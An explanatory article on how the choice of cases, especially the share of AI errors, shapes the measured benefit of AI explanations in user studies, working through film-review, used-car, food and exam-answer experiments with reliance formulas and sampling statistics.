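# How the choice of examples affects studies of whether AI explanations are useful

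## What does a study of AI explanations measure?

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. By default, a system that reads X-rays or prices used cars gives an output without reasons. An explanation is additional information that tells the user something about how the system reached that output, or appears to. Whether an explanation is useful depends on the people using it, so researchers run experiments in which participants work through a small number of cases. Each case consists of one input, the AI's output and, in some conditions, an explanation. The researchers record what participants decide and what they think of the system. The choice of cases, especially how many of the AI's mistakes they include, can change the results.

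In a typical trial, from *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the participant reads an IMDb film review and sees the AI's verdict on whether it is positive or negative. The ten words that most influenced the verdict are highlighted in blue if they pushed the model towards "positive" and red if they pushed it towards "negative", with darker shades for stronger effects. The participant then judges whether the reviewer liked the film, and repeats this for twenty reviews in total. The researchers know the right answers because IMDb reviewers also score the films.

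Every participant in that experiment saw highlights. Some saw the full set, while for others the researchers greyed out the words that readers would probably consider irrelevant. This compares two types of explanation, but can't show whether highlights are better than none. For that, an experiment needs a group without explanations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. Some participants worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with an explanation. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of the recommendation, and comparing the last two measures what the explanation adds.

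Everything else should stay the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each listing had the same photographs, technical details and asking price in every condition, and only the block with the AI's assessment differed. In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) add that a fair comparison of two explanation methods must also use the same model and task, since some models and tasks are easier to explain than others.

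### Kinds of explanation

Highlighting is the most common kind of explanation. It marks words in a text or regions in a picture, with colour showing how much each contributed to the model's output. Lai and colleagues generated their highlights with LIME, a popular technique that alters an input many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted list of words to those changes.

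An explanation can also consist of similar examples. In the food experiment, one version showed four other plates that the AI categorised as similar to the one in question, and left participants to work out what the plates had in common. The other version listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

Language models can now write arguments for their own answers, which makes written reasoning easy to produce. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write a short rationale for each price verdict. An explanation can also give both sides, as in one condition of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), where participants read why the AI's answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect.

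Highlights, examples and rationales all concern a single output. Some researchers instead describe the model's internal parts. A neural network consists of many small computing units, and a description is a short label, such as "dates" or "dog ears", for what one unit or a group of units responds to.

### The outcomes

Decision accuracy is the share of cases that participants ultimately get right with the AI's help. It is the most common outcome, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found it in 16 of the 22 experiments it reviewed. Accuracy alone doesn't show when participants followed the AI's advice, so many researchers also split the cases by whether the AI was right. Acceptance of correct advice is how often participants follow the AI when it is right. Acceptance of wrong advice, which most papers call over-reliance, is how often they follow it when it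 is wrong. Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported over-reliance. The share is probably lower in the field as a whole, because the review included only papers that objectively measured reliance on correct and incorrect advice.

Participants can agree with the AI without being influenced by it. For example, somebody who reads a glowing film review may answer "positive", as the AI did, without paying any attention to the AI's answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments addressed this by asking for the participant's own answer first, then showing the advice and allowing a revision, so that researchers could count how often people changed their answers. In single-step designs, including the film-review and used-car trials, acceptance means only that the participant and the AI gave the same answer.

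Studies measure other outcomes with questionnaires. To measure reported trust, they ask participants to rate a statement such as "I trust the AI system's outputs", which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used. To measure perceived usefulness, Lai and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the AI's information was helpful and whether it made the task easier.

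These ratings are easy to collect but predict behaviour poorly. In the food experiment, people trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients, but caught more of the AI's errors with the similar examples. Schmidt and Biessmann tried to infer trust from behaviour instead. They divided how closely participants' answers tracked the model's outputs by how closely they tracked the true labels, and took a ratio above one as a sign that people relied too much on the model.

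Studies also measure whether participants can predict what the model will do, which researchers call simulation. In forward simulation, participants see a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation with language models to compare highlights put into words with reasons that the models write themselves.

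In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both forward and counterfactual tests with 32 undergraduates, using film-review excerpts and personal records from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, made predictions, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. Across both tests, LIME raised participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income records and by about one point on the film reviews, a change that could easily have been due to chance. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them in the counterfactual test.

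Hase and Bansal also balanced their cases by whether the model was right. A good model is usually right, so on an ordinary sample a participant could predict most of its answers by working out the true answer and ignoring the model. The choice of cases therefore determines whether the test measures how well participants understand the model.

Predicting an AI's output and making decisions with its help are separate skills, and results for one may not carry over to the other. Buçinca and colleagues tested both using the same plates of food. Participants trusted and preferred the similar examples when they had to predict the AI's output, but preferred the ingredient lists when they had to judge the food. The researchers argue that this happened because a prediction task forces people to pay attention to the AI, while people making a decision can skim or skip the explanation.

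### Right or wrong, agree or disagree

When a decision has two options, each trial falls into one of four cells. The percentages below come from participants in Mishra and colleagues' study who saw only the AI's price verdict. The AI was right on 75% of the listings.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant agrees** | Accepts correct advice: 50.8% of trials | Accepts wrong advice (over-reliance): 14.1% |
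| **Participant disagrees** | Rejects correct advice (under-reliance): 24.2% | Rejects wrong advice: 10.9% |

The correct decisions are in the top left and bottom right cells, which add up to an accuracy of about 62%. Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict. Each acceptance rate is calculated within one column. Participants accepted about 68% of the correct verdicts and about 56% of the wrong ones.

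How often a participant accepts correct AI outputs and how often they accept wrong ones both depend on the participant's discrimination and acceptance threshold. Discrimination is how well they tell correct outputs from wrong ones. The acceptance threshold is how convincing any output has to look before they accept it. Suppose a participant accepts nine out of ten correct outputs and nine out of ten wrong ones, then grows suspicious and accepts five out of ten of each. Their over-reliance has almost halved, but only because their threshold has risen; they are no better at telling which outputs are wrong. If they had still accepted nine of the correct outputs but only five of the wrong ones, their discrimination would have improved.

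An explanation can change how readily people agree with an AI or how well they tell its correct advice from its wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance, and the two increases did not differ detectably from each other. Accuracy still rose by about three points, because the AI was right three times out of four and participants agreed with it more often. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the explanations made participants more willing to agree but no better at spotting errors. That seems right, but each participant saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in spotting them.

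Earlier data show no clearer pattern. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When participants' own answers conflicted with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases if the AI was right and in about 20% if it was wrong. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they usually kept their own answer in both situations. Four of the datasets included conditions with explanations, sixteen in total, and these showed no consistent change in either discrimination or threshold. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a parallel result for 14 AI models acting as judges. Plausible explanations made the models readier to accept answers in general, with no clear average change in their ability to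 tell good answers from bad.

If participants accept wrong advice less often after an experiment shows them the AI's failures, the explanation may have helped them see where the model makes mistakes, or the failures may have made them doubt all its advice. Over-reliance falls in both cases, so researchers can tell them apart only by measuring how often participants accept correct advice.

### A few cases standing in for all the others

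Researchers want to draw conclusions about every case a model will ever be used on, but judging a case takes time, so each participant sees only a small number. In the used-car experiment, participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each of 16 listings, and the median participant needed 17 minutes for the session. Most experiments give each person between 8 and 30 cases. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used 8, the film-review trial used 20, and an experiment with plates of food used 24. A few use more, such as one dataset in Berger and colleagues' collection, for which each person read 50 beer reviews.

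Recruiting more people doesn't close that gap. Mishra and colleagues collected 3,840 decisions, but these covered only 64 car listings, and the AI was wrong on 16 of them. All the experiment's evidence about wrong advice comes from those 16 cars. In their statistical model, the rate of correct final decisions varied substantially between listings but practically not at all between participants.

Comparing conditions won't reveal an unusual selection of cases either, because every condition normally uses the same ones. Readers have to learn from the paper how the researchers picked them. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the research agency of the US Department of Defense, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) urged authors to report their methods as fully as experimental psychologists do. They listed participants, instructions, procedures, tasks, measures and control conditions,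 but did not list the selection of cases as a separate item.

In the film-review trial, the reviews were chosen deliberately. The model classified 85.2% of its test reviews correctly, so twenty reviews drawn at random would include about three that it misclassified, but the participants saw ten.

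## How do researchers choose the cases, and can the choice decide the result?

Lai and colleagues included so many of the model's mistakes because they wanted to study how people respond when the AI is wrong. Otherwise, they drew the reviews at random, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. In their first experiment, they gave every participant the same twenty reviews rather than drawing a new set for each person.

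Each of these decisions has a drawback. The table lists the main ways of choosing cases, which researchers often combine. For example, a balanced sample can be a fixed set or a new draw for each participant.

| Design | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural-rate sample**: AI errors are as common as in actual use | Estimates what the explanation does in ordinary use | Each participant sees few wrong outputs, so estimates of over-reliance are imprecise |
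| **Balanced sample**: the AI is right on half of the cases and wrong on half | Gives as much evidence about wrong advice as about correct advice | Errors are far more common than in use, which changes the average result and may make participants suspicious |
| **Fixed set**: every participant sees the same cases | Stops differences in case difficulty from blurring the comparison between conditions | The result depends on a few cases, and one or two odd ones can dominate it |
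| **Fresh draw per participant** | Spreads the evidence over many cases | Some participants get harder sets than others, which adds noise |
| **Algorithmic choice of representative cases** | Covers much of the data or the model's behaviour with few cases | The cases represent only what the algorithm measures, and rare errors may be missing |
| **Hand-picked cases** | Lets researchers include a behaviour that a random draw would probably miss | Researchers may favour cases that suit their explanation, knowingly or not |

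If a study's cases include too many or too few AI errors, researchers can partly correct for this afterwards by reweighting the results to match the AI's real accuracy. Reweighting doesn't help if the cases were unusual in some other way.

### The film-review experiments

Lai and colleagues ran two experiments on whether greying out irrelevant words makes the highlights more useful, and the second showed how much the choice of reviews had mattered in the first. Greying could plausibly help because wrong predictions often rest on irrelevant words. In one positive review that the model misjudged, the words highlighted as signs of a negative opinion included "this" and "to". With those words in grey, a larger share of the remaining highlights point to the right answer.

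The first experiment had 118 participants in three groups of about 40. A control group saw the full highlights. The other two groups first showed what they considered relevant in ten separate reviews. One group wrote down important words, while the other agreed or disagreed with each word that LIME had highlighted. The researchers trained a small model on each person's answers and used it as a filter to choose which highlights to grey out for that person in the main task.

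Filtering brought no clear benefit. The people who had written down their own words had the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance, though the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.09 for accuracy and p = 0.06 for over-reliance).

The researchers found that participants' mistakes clustered heavily in two of the twenty reviews. Filtering reduced mistakes on those two but increased them on others, especially in the group that had written down words. That group had also given its filters poor material to learn from. Its members supplied about 11 different words each, compared with 52 in the other group, and none of their ten most common words signalled a negative review. Their filters often greyed out "best" and "like", which are useful clues to a reviewer's opinion.

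The disappointing result could therefore have come from poor filters or from an unlucky set of reviews. The second experiment, with 161 participants in four groups, helped separate these possibilities. It used one filter for everybody, trained on the majority opinion of the people who had judged LIME's words in the first experiment. Two groups saw the original twenty reviews, one with full highlights and one with filtered highlights. For the other two groups, the researchers drew reviews at random, still with ten correct and ten wrong predictions.

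On the random reviews, filtering raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%, both statistically significant differences. Participants became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, rather than simply more doubtful of the AI. They agreed with it less often overall (63.3% of the time, down from 69.0%), but because the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews, these figures imply that their acceptance of correct advice rose slightly, from 93.6% to 95.1%.

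On the original twenty reviews, the same filter again made no significant difference, and the trend was slightly negative. The AI, the task, the filtering method and the recruitment platform were the same as in the random-review groups, and only the reviews differed. Someone who had repeated the experiment with new participants and the old reviews would have become more confident that filtering doesn't work.

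The researchers tested the filter separately on each set of reviews, and finding a significant effect on only one set doesn't prove that the two effects differ. With about 40 people per group, chance could account for some of the gap. Still, the estimated effects were in opposite directions, and they had now twice found no benefit with the fixed set. Lai and colleagues conclude that the fixed set biased their results, which seems the most likely explanation. They had drawn its twenty reviews at random, and the set had looked representative to them.

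Participants' ratings hardly depended on which set of reviews was used. In the second experiment, filtering made people feel they understood the AI better on both sets, but it did not change how useful they found the AI or how demanding they found the task on either set. Perceived usefulness had risen in the first experiment, but the researchers attribute that to participants having had a say in the filter. It makes sense that the ratings were similar across sets, since greying out words makes the highlights look tidier on any review, whether or not it leads to a better decision. Because of this similarity, the ratings gave no sign of a problem with the fixed set.

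### Why more participants don't solve the problem

An explanation's effect varies from case to case. The filter may remove a misleading word from one review and grey out the best clue in another. Suppose the effect on accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across reviews. If researchers draw twenty reviews at random, the average effect on those twenty will typically differ from the average effect on all reviews by about 15/√20, or 3.4 points, which is the standard error from the choice of cases.

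Adding participants doesn't reduce this error. Suppose an experiment with 80 participants has a further standard error of 3 points because people differ. The combined standard error is √(3.4² + 3²), or about 4.5 points. With 8,000 participants, the part due to people shrinks to 0.3 points, but the total is still about 3.4. A 95% confidence interval for the average effect on all reviews would extend almost 7 points in each direction, and the gain that Lai and colleagues found on random reviews was itself about 7 points.

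Over-reliance can be measured only on the cases where the AI is wrong, which are ten of the twenty in a balanced set. If the standard deviation is still 15 points, the standard error rises to 15/√10, or about 4.7 points.

When researchers draw a new random set of cases for each participant, adding participants also adds cases. The film-review model misclassified about 74 of the 500 reviews in its test set. With random draws, the evidence about wrong advice could come from all of these errors instead of the same ten.

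Fixed sets do have an advantage, and Lai and colleagues chose one to reduce variance. When both conditions use the same reviews, the difficulty of each review affects both equally and cancels out of the comparison. With separate random draws, one group may get harder reviews than the other. Differences in how much the explanation helps from review to review don't cancel out, however. A fixed set therefore shows more precisely whether the explanation helps, but only on those particular cases.

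Researchers can get some of both advantages by drawing a new set of cases for each pair of participants and putting one member of the pair in each condition. They can also prepare several sets in advance and assign participants to them at random, as long as every set appears in every condition.

### Treating the cases as a random sample

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone ran experiments on AI explanations. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for testing people on a few words and then drawing conclusions about language in general. Their statistics accounted for variation between people but not between words.

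Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, offered a general remedy. They recommend mixed models with crossed random factors, which treat both the participants and the stimuli (here, the cases) as samples from larger populations. "Crossed" means that each participant responds to many cases and each case gets responses from many participants. For an experiment on explanations, a simple version is:

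*y* = *a* + *bx* + *p* + *c* + *dx* + *e*

Here *y* is the outcome of one trial, and *x* is 1 if the participant saw an explanation and 0 otherwise. The average outcome without an explanation is *a*, and *b* is the average effect of the explanation, which the researchers want to know. *p* is how much better or worse this participant does than average, *c* is how much easier or harder this case is than average, *d* is how much more or less the explanation helps on this case than on average, and *e* is noise.

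In the example with twenty reviews, *d* has a standard deviation of 15 points. A model that includes *d* adds this variation to the uncertainty about *b*. If researchers include *c* but leave out *d*, they allow some cases to be harder than others, but they still assume that the explanation helps equally on all of them. Their confidence interval will then be too narrow.

Judd and colleagues used hypothetical data and several well-known datasets from social psychology to show that ignoring variation between participants or between stimuli can bias results substantially. Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explains that if an analysis ignores variation between stimuli, its results apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli, and a significant finding may disappear with a different but comparable set. The film-review experiments show that a null result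 can be just as dependent on the choice of stimuli.

The remedy is limited because ten wrong predictions are too few to estimate accurately how much an effect varies between cases. The model also assumes that the cases are a random sample from the population of interest, and fitting it does not reveal whether the researchers chose them another way. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticises the literature on stimulus selection for recommending dozens or even hundreds of stimuli while paying little attention to how researchers should pick them. The blog argues that researchers should care more about whether their stimuli produce an effect for the reason they have in mind.

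Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warned that using too few stimuli can make it unclear what an experiment is testing, as well as limiting how far its result generalises. For example, if the highlights in a couple of reviews happened to give away the answer, an experiment on highlighting would partly measure the effect of those hints, and running more trials with the same reviews wouldn't reveal the mistake.

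### Letting an algorithm choose

If people can look at only a few cases, a researcher might prefer to choose a representative set deliberately instead of relying on luck. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, proposed a method for this called SP-LIME, short for "submodular pick". It looks for a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many of the model's important features as possible. For a model that classifies text, it works as follows:

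1. LIME produces its list of weighted words for every case in the pool.
2. The algorithm puts the weights in a grid, with one row per case and one column per word. It ignores whether a weight is positive or negative.
3. It calculates the overall importance of each word by adding up the word's column and taking the square root. A word with a weight of 1 in nine cases has an importance of 3, and a word with that weight in a single case has an importance of 1.
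4. It picks the case whose words have the highest total importance.
5. It then adds the case that contributes the most importance from words not yet covered, and repeats this step until it reaches the number of cases that a person is willing to inspect.

The last step prevents repetition. If the first case already has "boring" and "plot" among its influential words, another case with only those two words adds nothing, however important they are. Finding the best set takes too much computation when the pool is large, but adding one case at a time guarantees at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible coverage.

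Ribeiro and colleagues compared SP-LIME with random choice in several tests, starting with simulated users. They planted misleading features in the training data and built pairs of models that had almost identical accuracy on the data available to the user but differed by at least five percentage points on new data. The simulated user looked at some explained cases, distrusted any planted feature that appeared in them, and chose the model that relied less often on those features. Across 800 runs, the user chose the better model more often with SP-LIME than with random choice, and the advantage was large when the user saw only a few cases.

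They then recruited people online to compare two models that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones. One model had learned to use incidental features such as words in the message headers. It correctly classified 94.0% of posts from the same collection, but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. The researchers had removed many of those features before training the other model, which correctly classified 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the web pages. Participants saw six posts with up to six highlighted words each, and had to say which model would work better in the real world. They did well even with random posts, but considerably better with posts that SP-LIME had selected. Each condition had 100 participants.

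In another test, participants looked at ten posts and marked words that the weaker model should ignore. The researchers retrained the model without those words and passed it on to new participants for two more rounds. When SP-LIME chose the posts, participants removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 when the posts were chosen at random, and the resulting models were more accurate on the websites.

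These results show that a good selection can help people find a widespread flaw. In the newsgroup data, the header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them from the atheism class. SP-LIME prioritizes words that influence many predictions, so it was well suited to showing people such a word. A flaw that affects one case in a thousand would add little to the coverage score, and people might never see it. The participants were also judging a model as a whole, which is a different task from deciding case by case whether to accept its advice.

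SP-LIME selects examples without regard to whether the model's output is correct, so the proportion of errors among them may differ from the model's usual error rate. Lai and colleagues used it to pick ten reviews, then asked participants what they considered relevant in each. The model had classified eight of the ten correctly, close to its usual accuracy.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, raised a different problem with representative examples, which is that people who see only typical examples tend to overgeneralise from them. The researchers therefore combined typical examples, called prototypes, with examples that the prototypes represent badly, called criticisms. Among handwritten digits, the prototypes might be neatly written sevens, and the criticisms might include a seven with a bar through it.

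Their algorithm, MMD-critic, needs a numerical measure of how similar any two examples are. It uses this to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far the prototypes as a group differ from the whole dataset:

MMD² = (average similarity among the prototypes) − 2 × (average similarity between prototypes and data) + (average similarity within the data)

The value is low when the prototypes resemble the data but not each other. The algorithm starts with no prototypes, tries adding each example, and keeps the one that lowers the value most. It repeats this until it has as many prototypes as the user asked for. To find criticisms, it compares each example's average similarity to the data with its average similarity to the prototypes, and looks for the examples where these differ most. An extra term in the calculation favours a varied set, so that the criticisms don't all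 come from the same part of the data.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a pilot study that asked participants which group of images a new image belonged to. Participants saw either all the images in each group, prototypes alone, prototypes with criticisms, or a small random selection. They were most accurate with prototypes and criticisms, but the researchers' slides list only three participants, who answered 21 questions each, so the result is suggestive at best. In the published NIPS reviews of the paper, *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016), one reviewer pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. The pilot didn't test this, so it couldn't show whether the algorithm's choice of atypical images mattered.

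A criticism in this sense is an unusual example, which an AI system may still classify correctly. Showing criticisms raises a similar problem to showing errors, because someone who sees five prototypes and five criticisms could easily conclude that half of the data is unusual. One remedy is to show how much of the data each example represents. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes a later variant of the method, ProtoDash, that gives each prototype a weight to show its importance.

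### Hand-picked cases

People who choose examples by hand seem to aim for roughly what these algorithms calculate. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compared people's selections with those of several simple rules, which used neural networks to measure how similar the items were. People's choices were closer to sets that together represented the whole collection than to sets of the individually most typical items or sets chosen only for variety.

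Researchers can have good reasons to pick cases by hand. A random sample of twenty may not include a rare but serious failure, so a researcher who wants to know whether people notice that failure has to add it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in an experiment with pictures of huskies and wolves, including two mistakes that pointed to a flaw they had deliberately built into the model. But readers see only the selected cases, so they can't easily tell whether the selection is sensible or makes the explanations look better than they are.

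Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, investigated whether an outsider could detect a flattering selection. They studied the choice between explanations of the same decision, which gives a provider much the same freedom as a choice between cases. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the AI's output, and a decision usually has many such explanations. In the researchers' fictional example, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have succeeded if she had identified as male. The bank claims to prefer explanations with as few changes as possible, but gives her the longer one to hide the role of gender. The researchers define an explanation as cherry-picked if another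 available one ranks higher on the criterion that the provider is supposed to follow.

They then considered what an auditor could discover at each of three levels of access. With full access, the auditor has the model, the code, the ranking criterion that the provider claims to have used, and the random seeds, which are numbers that let others reproduce a program's random choices. With partial access, some of this is missing. With explanation-only access, the auditor sees only the finished explanations.

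With full access, an auditor could sometimes detect the deception. In one test on a standard dataset of personal records, the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the original record but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor could rerun the code and find closer explanations that the provider had passed over. The deception was harder to detect when the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, because many explanations tied. There were no discrepancies in the first ten records and eight in the first hundred. An auditor who checked ten of those hundred at random would have had roughly a 42% chance of missing all eight, so an audit can fail because of which cases it happens to include.

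An auditor with full access can rerun the code and confirm that the stated procedure produces the explanations in question, but can't confirm that the provider tried no other procedure. A provider can look at all the explanations first, decide which one to show, and then announce a reasonable-sounding criterion that favours it. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance". The selection can be misleading even if everything the provider discloses is accurate and reproducible.

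An auditor with partial access could miss the ban on sensitive features because ordinary randomness can hide its effect. The researchers varied the random seeds for training the model and for searching for explanations, and ran each version with and without the ban. If the ban made explanations visibly worse, an auditor could look for unusually poor ones. But in 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations under the ban needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones, and so looked better. This was possible because the program stops at the first explanation that works instead of searching for the best. Changing the seed often affected the explanations more than the ban did. A more thorough search would probably make the ban harder to hide, but the researchers also found large differences between search methods, and a provider could choose among those to hide it.

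Detection was practically impossible with the explanations alone. The researchers identify one exception, when the explanations contradict the provider's description of the model. If a bank says it uses a linear formula, but its explanations imply a pattern that no linear formula could produce, something in its account must be false.

Readers of an experiment on AI explanations rarely have as much information as an auditor with full access. They may learn which cases participants saw, but usually not which other sets the researchers considered or tried in a pilot. Because checking afterwards is so unreliable, Hinns and colleagues recommend restricting the provider's choices in advance, for example by requiring the provider to use seeds it has already declared. Researchers could apply the same rule to their cases by publishing the pool, the selection method and the random seed before they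 collect data. They could still draw an unlucky set of twenty reviews, as Lai and colleagues did, but readers would know that nobody had chosen it for its results.

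## How does the share of AI errors in the sample change the measured benefit?

Publishing the pool, the selection method and the random seed makes it hard for researchers to pick flattering cases, but they still have to decide how many of the AI's errors to include. That decision can change the result even if participants respond to correct and wrong advice in the same way.

### The formula

Suppose a participant has two options, such as "overpriced" and "not overpriced", and the AI recommends one of them. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy in the sample, so the error share is 1 − *p*. Let *c* be the rate at which participants accept correct advice and *w* the rate at which they accept wrong advice.

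The AI is right on a fraction *p* of the cases. On these, participants are right whenever they accept the advice, which contributes *p* × *c* to their accuracy. On the other cases, they are right whenever they reject the advice, because only the correct option is left. This contributes (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*). Adding the two gives:

accuracy = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

An explanation can change *c*, *w* or both. Subtracting the accuracy without the explanation from the accuracy with it, and writing Δ for a change, gives:

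change in accuracy = *p* × Δ*c* − (1 − *p*) × Δ*w*

In a balanced sample, where the AI is right on half the cases, a one-point rise in acceptance of correct advice counts as much as a one-point fall in acceptance of wrong advice. If the AI is right on 90% of the cases, the rise counts nine times as much as the fall.

In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.7 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 2.3. The AI was right on 75% of the listings, so the formula gives a gain of 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about three points, which is what Mishra and colleagues found. With the same acceptance rates, the gain would have been 1.2 points in a balanced sample and 4.0 points with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

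The film-review experiment shows the opposite pattern. On the random reviews, Lai and colleagues' filter raised acceptance of correct advice by only 1.5 points but cut acceptance of wrong advice by 12.9 points. The measured benefit was 7.2 points in their balanced sample, but it would be only 3.2 points at the model's usual accuracy of about 85%.

An explanation might also just make people more likely to agree with the AI. If it raises both acceptance rates by ten points, accuracy stays the same in a balanced sample, because the extra correct decisions and the extra mistakes cancel out. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by eight points, even though the gap between the two acceptance rates does not change.

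With more than two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice isn't enough, because the participant may choose another wrong answer instead. The formula then needs an extra term, *r*, for the share of these rejections that end in the right answer:

accuracy = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*) × *r*

With four options, someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time (*r* = 1/3). If an explanation reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 12 percentage points, accuracy on those cases therefore rises by only four points. An explanation can also change *r*, for example by containing a clue to the right answer.

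Researchers can avoid estimating *r* by reporting participants' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this for an experiment in which participants solving visual puzzles saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. After the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. The explanations therefore lowered overall accuracy by an estimated 2.8 × *p* points, where *p* is the AI's accuracy. That is 2.1 points at the 76% accuracy that the researchers told participants to expect, and 1.7 points at the 62.5% that the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved on 16 of the puzzles. The difference between the effects on right and wrong answers could easily have been due to chance.

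### Five ways to present an exam answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati wanted to test explanations on people who couldn't check the AI's answers themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and used physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew the basics of these subjects but would struggle to solve such problems.

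The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only each problem and R1's answer. A second group also saw the reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw one-sided explanations, which gave only reasons to believe the answer, and the other saw two-sided explanations, which gave reasons for and against it.

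Each participant judged eight answers as correct or incorrect. They received $3 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct judgement. The problems often had four options, but participants only answered yes or no, so the formula for two options applies.

Palod and colleagues used eight problems, four of which R1 answered incorrectly. They balanced the sample because participants who trust a nearly perfect AI are usually right, even if they don't evaluate its answers. With such an AI, every kind of explanation would appear to work well.

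Every participant saw the same four problems, plus four that the researchers drew at random for each person. Each set of four had two correct answers and two wrong ones, so half of all the judgements of wrong answers concern the same two problems.

The acceptance rates in the table below come from the paper. The accuracies are calculated from those rates with the formula, and the paper gives accuracies only for the balanced sample.

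| Participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy if AI is right on 50% | Accuracy if AI is right on 75% | Accuracy if AI is right on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 56.8% | 58.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 70.8% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 61.8% | 64.3% |
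| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 67.8% | 72.1% |

The calculated accuracies for the balanced sample match those in the paper's appendix. The figures in the main text differ from these by up to 1.3 points for four of the groups.

In Palod and colleagues' table, both the two-sided explanation and the reasoning summary led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone, although they conclude that only the two-sided explanation did. People who saw the reasoning summary accepted 66.0% of correct answers and 51.0% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for people who saw only the answer. The reasoning trace also improved both, but it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a negligible 0.2 points. Only the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers. The two-sided explanation reduced it the most, by 7.3 points, so it still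 looks like the most promising way to help people catch errors.

The evidence that the two-sided explanation helps more is weak, however. In the researchers' regression, people who saw it judged significantly more accurately than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.03). But a simple comparison of the two groups' accuracies gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points in favour of the answer alone to 17.0 points in favour of the two-sided explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-sided explanation and those who saw the one-sided one, even in the balanced sample.

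### How the ranking reverses

If we take the acceptance rates at face value, the two-sided explanation scores higher than the one-sided one in the balanced sample, 60.4% to 58.0%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the two-sided explanation would score lower, 66.2% to 70.8%.

People who saw the one-sided explanation accepted 6.3 points more of the correct answers than people who saw the two-sided one, but also 11.1 points more of the wrong ones. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, these effects cancel out when 6.3 × *p* = 11.1 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 11.1/17.4, or about 64%. The one-sided explanation leads to more correct judgements than the two-sided one only when the AI's accuracy is above that.

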